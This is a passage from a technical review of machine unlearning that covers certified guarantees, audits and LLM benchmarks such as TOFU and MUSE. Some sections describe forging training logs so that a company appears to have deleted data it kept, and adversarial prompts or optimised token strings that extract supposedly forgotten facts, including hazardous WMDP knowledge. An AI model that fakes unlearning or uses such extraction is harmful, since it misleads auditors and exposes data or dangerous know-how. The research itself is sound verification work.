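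Radić and colleagues allow for noise by using a reference like that of Sekhari and colleagues, in which the retrained model also passes through the unlearning procedure. Enough noise would make 65 and 95 hard to tell apart, but it would also make the threshold useless. They therefore require the procedure to stay close to the retrained model when there is nothing to delete. Let u be the probability that the noise moves the threshold by more than some distance r, where r is less than half the gap between the two targets. For two datasets, one of their bounds on the Rényi version of ε at order α is then

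ε ≥ ln(1/u) − (α/(α − 1)) · ln 2

With targets of 65 and 95, we can take r = 14. At order 10, if the noise moves the threshold by more than 14 degrees in 1% of cases, ε must be at least 3.8. If it does so in only one case in a million, ε must be at least 13, so a more dependable threshold means a weaker unlearning guarantee.

Such conflicts are common among simple learners. For a basic kind of support vector machine, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart after a single deletion, so with any fixed amount of Gaussian noise, no finite ε holds for all datasets. Radić and colleagues also construct conflicts for any learner that minimises its number of errors, provided a limited number of examples can single out each rule it could learn. They fill the forget set with enough examples of one rule to outweigh all the retained data. The trained model then follows that rule whatever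 the retained data are, so the retained data determine the result only after the deletion.

The problem also arises with convex losses. The earlier example of two datasets that both averaged 5 shows this, because an average minimises a convex loss. Radić and colleagues find the same problem in ridge regression. The certified methods for convex models avoid it by using the retained data or a stored summary of them.

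### What a model would have to memorise

If a forget-only method works for every request, the trained model must contain whatever information distinguishes the possible answers. Radić and colleagues measure this in bits of information about the training data. In the threshold example, someone might delete the lowest positive reading, the lowest two, or the lowest three. To handle up to m deletions, the model must contain enough information to find the next threshold each time.

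For n examples and N possible readings, they construct datasets for which the ordinary threshold carries log₂(N/n) bits of information about the data. Exact forget-only unlearning of up to m examples needs at least

m · log₂(N/n)

bits, provided that m is at most half of n. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 possible readings, the ordinary threshold carries 10 bits, while supporting 100 deletions takes at least 1,000. A single threshold on that scale can hold at most about 20 bits, so the developer would have to keep something else alongside it. Approximate unlearning lowers the requirement, by an amount that depends on ε and on the noise.

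A language model memorises far more than a threshold does, but it cannot store all its training data. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, or about a ninth of a bit per token if it trained on a trillion tokens. It may not need to store everything, since the bounds require only enough information to find the right answer for each permitted request. Radić and colleagues have not calculated bounds for modern language models, and they leave open whether a certified method could use what large models already memorise.

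These results also don't rule out success in particular cases. A forget-only method can work when the retained data make little difference to the answer, or when it replaces them with similar data from elsewhere. It can also meet a weaker standard, such as stopping the model from reciting a text. But they give a developer good reason to doubt any claim that a forget-only method matches retraining for arbitrary requests, unless she knows what extra information the model stores.

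### Writing the order into the definition

One way to answer the objection about order is to make the order of the stages part of A, so that the reference is a model that went through the same stages in the same order without the forget set. This is easy to specify because the developer normally knows the order. Some choices remain open, however. Preference tuning often uses answers that the model itself wrote, so the developer must decide whether to train the reference model on the original model's answers, which the forget set may have influenced, or on new ones.

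Fixing the order makes the target clear but does not help a forget-only method reach it. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the four versions of each model already shared a target, and unlearning still affected them differently. The conflicts that Radić and colleagues found are unrelated to order.

A stricter definition would fix every detail of the run, including the order of individual examples and the random seeds, so that the target is one exact set of parameters. Abdullah X's replay method does this, but he still had to choose among several versions of "the same run without these examples". A developer can leave gaps, regroup the remaining examples, or shorten the affected batches, and on his smallest model these three options gave three different results. If a deletion empties every batch that contributes to an update, the developer must also decide whether to skip that update.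 This choice affects the result because the optimizer can change the parameters even when the gradient is zero. Abdullah X does not claim that his choices are the only right ones.

The records take up little space. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and the list of examples came to 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a single checkpoint. The log keeps the identifiers of the deleted examples, which could be a problem if an identifier reveals whose data it was. The main burden is still the computation for the replay, which approaches that of the full run when deletions are scattered.

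Fixing every random choice would also make A(D\F) a single point, so an approximate method could satisfy the definition only if the developer added noise to both models, as in the earlier regression. Fixing the order of the stages and leaving the seeds random therefore makes more sense. The reference is then a well-defined distribution, but sampling from it requires the retained data and the full training procedure, and each sample takes a full training run if the forget set was used early in pretraining.

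## Whether indistinguishability can be tested

A regulator who wants to check that a company has removed someone's data can inspect the finished model, examine its training records, or run the company's unlearning procedure many times and compare the results with retrained models. Inspecting the finished model alone proves almost nothing, because different data can produce the same parameters.

### Forging a training record

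Suppose the toy model from the background trains on two examples at a time, 4 and 8. With a squared loss, the step depends only on their average, 6, so a batch of 5 and 7 would move θ by the same amount. If the owner of the 8 asks for deletion, the company can leave the model unchanged and replace the batch in its training log with 5 and 7. An inspector who repeats the step from the log will get the recorded parameters.

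Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. Large batches make it easier because averages vary less than individual examples. If σ² is the total variance of one example's update, the average over b examples lies further than τ from its expected value with probability at most

σ² / (bτ²)

With σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples per batch, that is at most 10%. Most batches then produce nearly the same step, so a company can usually find a substitute batch that omits the deleted example.

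Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network for handwritten digits. For each batch that contained a deleted image, they drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose step came closest to the original step. With 1,000 images per batch, the parameters after the forged step were about 0.000001 away from the recorded ones. The error stayed below 0.0001 when they drew substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set.

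"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's parameters nor a list of saved checkpoints can prove deletion. A company can credibly claim only that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, and it must run that procedure in a way that outsiders can audit. This applies to certified methods too, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't apply if the company ran a different one.

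Thudi and colleagues also argue that forging makes approximate unlearning ill-defined, because an unchanged model would count as unlearned. They are right about any definition that requires only that the model's parameters could have arisen without the deleted data. The (ε, δ) definition also takes into account how often parameters arise, which is why the toy procedure that always returned 2.5 failed it. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose forged batches with whatever frequencies reproduce the original distribution of models. But the company would then be drawing batches differently from the original training procedure, so the result would not be the retrained distribution in the definition. Forging therefore doesn't invalidate the (ε, δ) definition, but it does mean that one model isn't enough to check whether the definition is met.

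### Catching a forgery

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) later disputed the claim about training records. It gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same training step. These conditions are quick to check and held at every sampled checkpoint, so a verifier who insists on reproducing each step exactly could catch a forger.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider it too strict to require exact reproduction when the original hardware is unavailable. They repeated honest training steps and measured how much rounding changed the results. For a small digit-recognition network, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. Forcing the software to add numbers in a fixed order reduced the difference to zero, but only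 on the same hardware.

Forged steps usually had much larger errors than honest ones. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, or at least 100 times with bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Replacing a single example worked better, but results varied. In bfloat16, with 100 examples per batch, the error ranged from no larger than honest rounding error to nearly 100,000 times larger. Forging was easiest for examples that the model already predicted well, since they hardly affect the step.

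A company has to forge every step in which the deleted example appeared, so one bad forgery can expose it. But the verifier must know how much error is normal. An honest company that trained on different hardware could fail a test with a threshold of 10⁻⁸. Developers of large language models also commonly train in bfloat16 with large batches, the conditions under which forging worked best. The largest network in these experiments had only 5.7 million parameters.

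Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable substitutes are. For an example with d numerical inputs, the volume of the region containing substitutes accurate to within τ shrinks at least as fast as

τ^((d − r)/2)

where r counts the directions in which changing the example hardly changes the step. In linear regression r is 2, so with ten inputs and τ = 0.01 the volume is of the order of 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants. Dixit and colleagues infer that forged data would have to look unusual and that a statistical test on the claimed batches could expose them. This is good evidence that nobody will hit on a forgery by chance, but a forger searches. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so a calculation about volumes does not carry over to it directly.

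These papers make the procedural approach of Thudi and colleagues look more practical than they suggested. A careful verifier with the checkpoints, the data and suitable hardware can probably detect the known forgeries. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs so that the company doesn't have to hand over its data. These proofs show that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. The paper also includes defences against two known ways of finding forged batches. All of these methods require the verifier to have more than the finished model.

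### A game with two models

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) formalizes indistinguishability as a game of the kind cryptographers use to define secure encryption.

1. An adversary chooses a training set. A challenger trains a model on it and gives her that original model, along with full descriptions of the training and unlearning procedures.
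2. She chooses the forget set.
3. The challenger produces one unlearned model and one retrained model and presents them in random order.
4. She guesses which is which.

In one version the adversary sees all the parameters, and in the other she can only query the models. The unlearning method passes if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half. "Negligibly" here means that the excess shrinks faster than one over any power of a security parameter λ, as 2^(−λ) does.

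Brimhall and colleagues played the game with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested the damped Newton step of Zhang and colleagues and three methods without guarantees. "Bad teacher" trains the model to behave like a random network on the forget set, "amnesiac" unlearning tries to reverse the training steps that used the forget set, and selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter most for that set.

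The adversary used two simple scores, one of which came from a membership inference attack. The other measured how much a candidate's outputs differed from the original model's on the forgotten images after random noise was added to them. She won more than 60% of 128 trials at every forget set size, and every trial when the forget set was a whole class. Against the Newton step with 1,000 deleted images, she won every trial using the second score, at every noise level from 0.00001 to 0.1.

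The methods without guarantees mostly failed because their models showed less sign of having been trained on the forgotten images than retrained models did. The second score distinguished unlearned models from retrained ones because the unlearned models tended to stay closer to the original. Computing this score requires a copy of the original, and Guo's definition doesn't guarantee indistinguishability to someone who has one. The result also doesn't refute the certificate for the Newton step, because with ε between 100 and 5,000, that certificate never ruled out a perfect distinguisher.

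### What the theorems rest on

Under the first theorem, no deterministic unlearning method can pass if training involves chance. The adversary has the original model and knows the procedure, so she can run it herself and get an exact copy of the unlearned model. The candidate that matches her copy is the unlearned one. If training is deterministic, she can retrain instead and identify the retrained model the same way, so the method passes only if it always returns exactly the model that retraining would.

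The adversary in this argument wins almost every time, so the method would fail even if the definition allowed her a small advantage, but it would pass if she could not see the original model. Guo and colleagues' method for linear models fails the game because its deletion step involves no randomness, yet its guarantee still protects against someone who sees only the new model. Whether an adversary is likely to have the original model depends on how the developer released it. Anyone may have kept a copy if the weights were downloadable, but customers of a chatbot never had one.

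A method can also lose the game without revealing anyone's data, because the adversary picked the data herself and the only secret is which of the two models came from retraining.

The second theorem concerns methods that add differentially private noise to a model's answers. Deletion leaves the model unchanged and only draws fresh noise for later answers. Brimhall and colleagues prove that such a method passes the test only if δ is negligible and ε is at most ln(1 + a negligible number). The adversary may put the entire training set in the forget set, and the model still does not change. To pass, it must therefore be indistinguishable from a model trained on no data, so it can be no more accurate than that model.

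Requiring a negligible ε severely limits what a model can learn. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per record, the group calculation for differential privacy multiplies it by a million when a million records are deleted, and the result is still less than 10⁻²⁴. The model has therefore learned nothing measurable from a million people. If ε is 0.1 per record, the same calculation gives 100,000, which permits any amount of learning. But a distinguisher can then be right up to 52.5% of the time, and an advantage of 2.5 percentage points over chance is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

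A model can stay accurate if the definition allows the distinguisher a small fixed advantage and limits the size of the forget set. Both changes are necessary, because an accurate model that never changes could not pass for an untrained one, even if the distinguisher were allowed to be right 52.5% of the time. Brimhall and colleagues suggest allowing a bounded advantage as future work. They also stress that the theorem covers noise added to answers and may not cover private training.

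The requirement is sensible in cryptography, where a longer key makes an attacker's advantage as small as one likes with little extra computation. Nobody knows of a comparable adjustment for neural network training, short of retraining the network.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) defines a game that gives an unlearning method a graded score. The game randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, which is the same size as the forget set and which the model is not trained on. The adversary gets the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and has to identify which set they came from. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible splits. The method's score is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient adversary can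 achieve.

Averaging over splits corrects a common error caused by bias in the attack. If an attack always misclassifies stock legal phrases as training data, and the forget set contains many of them, even a retrained model will appear to have been trained on that set. When the two sets are swapped, the same bias has the opposite effect, so averaging cancels it and retraining always has an advantage of exactly zero. The game also needs no retrained models. But a model with random parameters has zero advantage too, so a perfect score does not mean that an unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

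### How many models a test needs

A tester who wants to prove that a method's ε is large has to estimate how often a distinguisher errs, and that takes many models. Let FP be the highest plausible share of retrained models that she wrongly flags, and FN the highest plausible share of unlearned ones that she misses. The definition then implies

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FP) / FN)

Suppose she classifies 450 models of each kind without a mistake. Her true error rate could still be above zero, because a test with a 0.67% error rate would classify 450 models correctly about once in 20 attempts (0.9933⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper limits on FP and FN are therefore both about 0.0067, and the formula gives ln(0.9933/0.0067) ≈ 5.

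| ε to establish | Models of each kind needed by a test that never errs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 5 | 447 |
| 10 | About 66,000 |

Testing an ε of 5 takes about 550 models of each kind if both limits have to hold at once with 95% confidence, or about 225 with a sharper calculation that counts all errors together. Either way, the number grows roughly in proportion to e^ε. Each unlearned model should start from its own original, because the definition includes the randomness of the original training. A test with 450 models of each kind therefore takes 900 training runs, 450 for the originals and 450 for the retrained models.

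Testing can show that ε is large but never that it is small, which only a proof about the unlearning procedure can establish. For example, an unlearned model could behave exactly like a retrained one unless someone types a particular string of 40 random characters, in which case it prints the deleted record. No feasible amount of testing would find the string, but the output it triggers distinguishes the two models perfectly, so no finite ε holds at a small δ.

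### An audit of certified methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide the candidate forget data into many batches. In each run, they train with a random half of the batches, unlearn them, and then guess from the final model which batches they used. Because they guess for every batch, a single model provides many tests of the unlearning. If unlearning is perfect, about half of the guesses are right, and they convert any accuracy above that into a lower bound on ε. The method requires no retrained models, but it does require repeating the original training.

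In July 2026, they applied it to a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For methods without certificates, they tried to identify 4,500 individual images and could skip any they were unsure about. They used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses, and ten more were enough to show very poor unlearning. When they deleted a random tenth of the images, the lower bound on ε was about 80 both for continued training on the retain set and for gradient ascent on the forget set followed by such training. Ten runs of the simple two-model test could not have proved any ε above zero, even with no mistakes.

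For the damped Newton step, the bound on ε was 142.5. Raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered it to 0.2, but the network's accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%. A low measured ε is therefore weak evidence that an unlearning method works unless the model also remains accurate.

These bounds assume δ = 0, whereas the certificates all allow a positive δ. Gaussian noise does not satisfy the definition with δ = 0 for any ε, so strictly speaking a large bound cannot refute such a certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extended the bounds to a positive δ, but the extension becomes useless when there are thousands of batches.

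The certified methods looked far better. Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning is one of the few certified methods for non-convex losses. Its lower bound on ε was about zero at every setting, including one where the certificate guaranteed only that ε was at most 100,000. Rewinding to a checkpoint also had small bounds, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Its proof requires training on the whole dataset at every step, and the network trained that way was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that anyone could detect afterwards.

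### Two readings of a bound near zero

The gap between zero and 100,000 could mean that the method unlearns far better than anyone can prove, because certificates assume the worst case at every step and real models may be much closer together than that. The gap could also mean that the audit was too weak to detect what remained.

For certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used only six batches of 750 images in their audit, because noise made smaller batches impossible to tell apart. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so a random guess would be correct one time in 20. By their formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have shown only that ε was at least about 3. The result is therefore informative about values of ε from 0 to 3, where the guesses could have succeeded but did not, and it cannot distinguish an ε of 4 from one of 100,000.

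The test also used only the network's confidence on the candidate images, whereas the certificate covers any test on the parameters. With ε = 100,000, the bound was already zero after the first of 4,041 noisy steps, so either that step hid nearly all trace of the deleted data or the test could not detect what was left.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used convex models, whose weights they could test directly, to find out how much of the gap came from the audit. They trained 50 models with a deletion and 50 without, fitted a bell curve to the weights in each group, and drew 200,000 test cases from the two curves. With that many cases, even a perfect score would have given a bound of only about 10.2.

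| Method and loss | Certified ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the trained weights, linear regression | 10 | 2.5 |
| Same | 20 | 4.4 |
| Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, cubic loss in one dimension | 100 | 2.3 |
| Same | 400 | 6.2 |

These bounds are much closer to the certificates than the ones for neural networks. A gap remains for the Newton step because the certificate requires enough noise to hide the largest distance between the unlearned and retrained weights that the proof allows. The actual distance was at most 22% of that maximum, even on the worst data the auditors could find. With a logistic loss, the distance was about 0.003% of the maximum, and the measured bound was zero again.

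For convex models, the first reading has direct support because some certificates are extremely pessimistic. This makes it more plausible that the certificate for noisy fine-tuning is pessimistic too, but it does not rule out a weak audit. The auditors changed the test as well as the model, so part of the improvement may have come from testing weights instead of outputs. A fairer comparison would also test the neural networks' weights.

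### Evaluation against many retrained models

The most direct test compares many unlearned models with many retrained ones. The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition used 512 of each. For every deleted photograph, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct label, looked for a rule that separated the two groups, such as a confidence threshold, and converted the rule's error rates into an estimate of ε. Entries scored higher for lower estimates and lost points if their models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

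With 512 models in each group, a rule that made no errors could establish an ε of about 5.1 for one photograph, so the competition was just large enough to detect moderately bad unlearning with statistical confidence. But each rule was applied to one photograph at a time. A distinguisher that combined weak signals from hundreds of deleted photographs could do better, so the scores may overstate how well the entries unlearned.

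Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) use a similar comparison to evaluate unlearning methods in *Attribute-to-Delete*. For each image, they compute a margin, which measures how strongly a model prefers the correct class to the others. They measure how much the distribution of margins across unlearned models diverges from the distribution across retrained ones. They do this for deleted, retained and new images, so a method cannot score well by damaging the model on images that were not deleted.

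Datamodel matching, the unlearning method in the same paper, aims directly at this target. It first predicts what a retrained model would output on each image, using a datamodel, which is a simple function that estimates how a network's output on one image depends on which examples were in its training set. It then fine-tunes the existing network until its outputs match the predictions. In the paper's experiments on image networks, this came closer to the retrained models than earlier methods without guarantees did.

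The approach avoids retraining when data is deleted, but fitting accurate datamodels beforehand can require training a great many networks on random subsets of the data. Checking the result also requires many retrained networks. Even if the margins match on every image, this only shows that the outputs match on each image separately.

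## What comparisons with retrained language models have found

The tests that compared hundreds of retrained networks used small image models. With language models, researchers have mostly used a single retrained model. They fine-tune a pretrained model on new material, then try to unlearn part of that material, called the forget set. For the reference, they fine-tune the original pretrained model on the same material without the forget set. They choose to delete fine-tuning material because they then have to repeat only the last stage of training, which takes the least compute.

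### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors were invented, a model could only have learned about them in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). For each case they also fine-tuned a reference model on only the remaining authors.

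For every question about a deleted author, they compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

They adjust each probability for answer length. They also reword the correct answer, because a fine-tuned model may favour the exact wording it trained on. One question is which genre an author called Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.5. A model that has never encountered her should usually have a ratio closer to 1.

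Each model produces a list of ratios, one per question. A two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of ratios below each value in two such lists and finds the widest gap. If 25% of the reference model's ratios lie below 1, for instance, and 55% of the unlearned model's do, the gap at 1 is 0.3. The test converts the widest gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both lists came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

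The test easily detects a model that has unlearned nothing. With 400 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on all the authors had a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 did badly. None scored above 0.01 when deleting two authors' data. When they deleted more, some of the resulting models scored well but were useless, and some produced gibberish. Newer methods pass easily, and researchers still use the measure. *TULIP* (September 2026) and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) both report it.

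### What a high forget quality leaves out

A high p-value means that the test found no difference, which is weak evidence of a match when there are few questions. With n ratios from one model and m from the other, a gap counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

For 40 questions the limit is 0.30. Suppose the reference model scores the correct answer above the wrong ones on 10 of the 40 questions, by chance. An unlearned model could do so on 22 and still pass, as long as the gap is no wider anywhere else. With 400 questions the limit falls to about 0.10, which is a gap of 38 questions.

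Small forget sets also make the score coarse. With 40 questions, a widest gap of three questions gives a forget quality of 0.9999, five questions give 0.92, and six give 0.77. Maini and colleagues got 0.77 when they compared two reference models, neither trained on the two authors in question. A score of 0.92 therefore does not establish that a method is better than one that scores 0.77.

The test also ignores which question each ratio came from. Suppose both lists contain ten low ratios. The reference model's low ratios could come from questions with easily guessed answers, and the unlearned model's from ten facts it has retained. If the two lists contain the same values, forget quality is still a perfect 1.

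Forget quality compares one unlearned model with one reference model, but fine-tuning with a different random seed would produce a different reference. The p-value accounts for randomness in the choice of questions but not in training, so even a perfect score gives no estimate of ε. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it infeasible to test language models against the (ε, δ) definition. They also warn that a model producing random words can pass, since it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so they always report forget quality together with a measure of how useful the model still is.

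### Membership inference against a retrained model

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real texts: the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles published after August 2023. They chose 7-billion-parameter base models that had not trained on these texts. They split the news articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a hold-out set, which no model trained on. The original model trained on the forget and retain sets, and the reference model trained only on the retain set.

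Their privacy measure uses a membership inference attack that tries to separate deleted articles from held-out ones. Here the AUC is the probability that a random deleted article looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out article. It was 0.47 for the reference model, close to a coin toss. They then calculate

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

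Almost every article the original model trained on looks more familiar than the held-out ones, so its AUC is near zero and its leakage is about −100%. If unlearning makes the deleted articles look less familiar than articles the model never trained on, the AUC can rise to 0.98, a leakage of about +109%. Either extreme reveals which articles were deleted.

The table gives some of the results for news. All scores except leakage run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the model's output shares with the true text or answer.

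| Model | Reciting deleted articles | Questions about deleted articles | Privacy leakage | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing answers about retained articles | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
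| NPO plus training on retained articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

A close match to the retrained model on one measure was a poor guide to the others. Of the eight methods tested, plain gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model on privacy, but it left the model unable to answer any questions about the retained articles. Adding training on the retained articles brought the score for questions about deleted articles to within about two points of the retrained model's, yet membership inference could still identify almost every deleted article.

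The retrained model scores well above zero on reciting and answering, since it can often guess part of an answer or a likely next phrase. MUSE nevertheless counts lower scores as better, as Yoon and colleagues point out, so a ruined model is rated above the retrained one on both. Lee and colleagues stopped gradient ascent and NPO when the model became less useful than the retrained one. Most developers could not do this because they have no retrained model to compare against. Even with this stopping rule, usefulness fell further when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set or made several deletions in a row.

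### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can test such measures on models whose training history is known. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a billion-parameter model with the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in various formats, and 30 without them. Of the 12 measures they tried, the truth ratio separated the two groups best, with an AUC of 0.95.

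The truth ratio did much worse in a relearning test. Researchers took models that appeared to have forgotten the facts and briefly trained both them and the reference model on those facts. A model that has lost the facts should relearn them no faster than the reference, which would give a score of 1. The truth ratio scored 0.43, which means many models that passed on this measure relearned the facts considerably faster than the reference. Membership inference had a different weakness, because storing a model's weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge, could make deleted material detectable again.

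Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods. On their combined forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge, the reference model scored 0.31. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, scored 0.97, but it scored 0.003 out of 1 on privacy because the resulting model differed so much from the reference. SimNPO ranked first overall, with a forgetting score of 0.32, almost the same as the reference. Another way of combining the scores produced a very different ranking.

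They chose each method's settings without consulting the reference model, because a developer would not normally have one. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* instead selects the settings with the best combination of forget quality and usefulness. This is a fair way to measure the best a method can achieve. But if researchers try many settings and keep the one closest to one reference model, a high p-value no longer has its usual meaning, and the result may not match another reference model trained with a different seed.

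### Benchmarks without a retrained model

Two other widely used benchmarks, WMDP and RWKU, have no retrained model to compare against. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *TULIP*. Researchers apply unlearning to an ordinary pretrained model and treat accuracy near 25%, the level expected from guessing, as success. RWKU covers 200 famous people and tests whether a model still reveals facts about them, including under adversarial questioning. Yoon and colleagues classify both benchmarks as tests of suppression.

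A score of 25% on WMDP, which is chance, would be the wrong target for unlearning in the original sense. A model retrained without a given set of biology papers would probably do better than chance, because it could still learn a good deal of the relevant biology from textbooks. Without the retrained model, nobody knows how much better. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon, so it is unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

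Hu and colleagues also found that unlearned models answer an ordinary question worse when it appears next to a question about deleted material, much as in the experiment that Ren and colleagues review. The models gave much less information about a different series of novels when the question about it appeared next to one about Harry Potter. There is no obvious reason why this would happen in a model never trained on Harry Potter, but Hu and colleagues had no such model to compare with.

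### Adversarial questions about forgotten authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether a high forget quality means that the facts are hard to recover. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and unlearned two authors with each of four methods. These were NPO, SimNPO, AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers) and RMU (which scrambles the model's internal activity on the deleted material). They then asked each model the 40 questions about the deleted authors in eight adversarial styles.

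A second language model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery. The gaps in the table follow from the p-values.

| Method | Forget quality | Widest gap in truth ratios | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 5 of 40 questions | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 3 of 40 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 5 of 40 | 75.3% |
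| RMU | 0.765 | 6 of 40 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | Not applicable | Not applicable | 87.5% |

The three methods with a forget quality above 0.91 lowered the recovery rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points, and the fourth, RMU, lowered it by 3.

The judge was not very reliable. One of the researchers checked ten responses without knowing the judge's scores and agreed with it on seven. Two of the disagreements were invented answers that the judge counted as recoveries. In one, an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but the model called them an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this answer 0.739, presumably because the sentence closely resembled the true answer. In the third disagreement, the response revealed the correct fact but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked responses are too few to estimate an error rate. Across all 1,280 responses,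 the judge's scores agreed closely with a measure of shared words, but a wrong answer worded like the true one would also score well on that measure.

To calculate forget quality, Gupta and colleagues needed a reference model that had never trained on the two authors, but they do not report asking it the adversarial questions. The recovery rates therefore cannot show how much knowledge survived unlearning, because some answers are easy to guess. In their main example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from the name. The attack also rephrased failed questions and tried again, which gives any model more chances to guess.

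If the reference model's recovery rate were 40%, fine-tuning would have raised the rate by 47.5 points, and SimNPO would have undone only 12.8 points of that increase. If the reference model's rate were 74%, SimNPO would match it almost perfectly. The true rate is probably closer to 40%, because some responses are very hard to explain as guesses. One unlearned model stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and another reproduced word for word a long sentence about the influence of an author's parents. The size of the failure is still unknown, but measuring it would require only 320 more questions and no further training.

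### When a test adds information

The test itself can also produce a high recovery rate. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), who include three of TOFU's five creators, argue that some tests teach a model the information they are supposed to detect.

Their first example concerns relearning, in which a tester briefly trains an unlearned model on retained data to see whether forgotten facts return. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, who were not in its training data. Evidently, either the biographies share patterns or the wrong options are recognisable. Maini and colleagues had noticed such patterns in an early draft of TOFU, where GPT-4 gave most authors birth years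 in the 1970s, and had varied the authors' attributes to remove the patterns. A tester could therefore mistake a rise in score caused by these patterns for evidence of surviving memories.

In the second example, an attack puts a specially optimised string of tokens in front of each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits. A published attack of this kind reached 55% accuracy on roughly 1,300 biology questions from WMDP. Specifying the right option out of four takes two bits, so answers to 55% of the questions take about 1,430 bits. The string could in principle contain all of those answers.

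Feng and colleagues showed that a prompt can raise the score of a model that never forgot anything. They trained a copy of a billion-parameter model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used the copy to optimise a string. Putting the string in front of each question raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not had this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. This doesn't show that published attacks work the same way, because their designers did not use a model that had memorised the test.

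Accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. In one attack, it was 53.9% when the model only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. The higher figure is little help in judging whether a chatbot would explain a dangerous procedure.

These criticisms apply only partly to the results of Gupta and colleagues. The model that wrote their adversarial questions had not been trained on TOFU, so it probably supplied few of the answers. The best check here too would be to run the same test on the reference model. Any improvement in the reference model comes from the test or from guessing, so only a larger improvement in the unlearned model suggests that some information survived unlearning.

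### Why one answer is not enough

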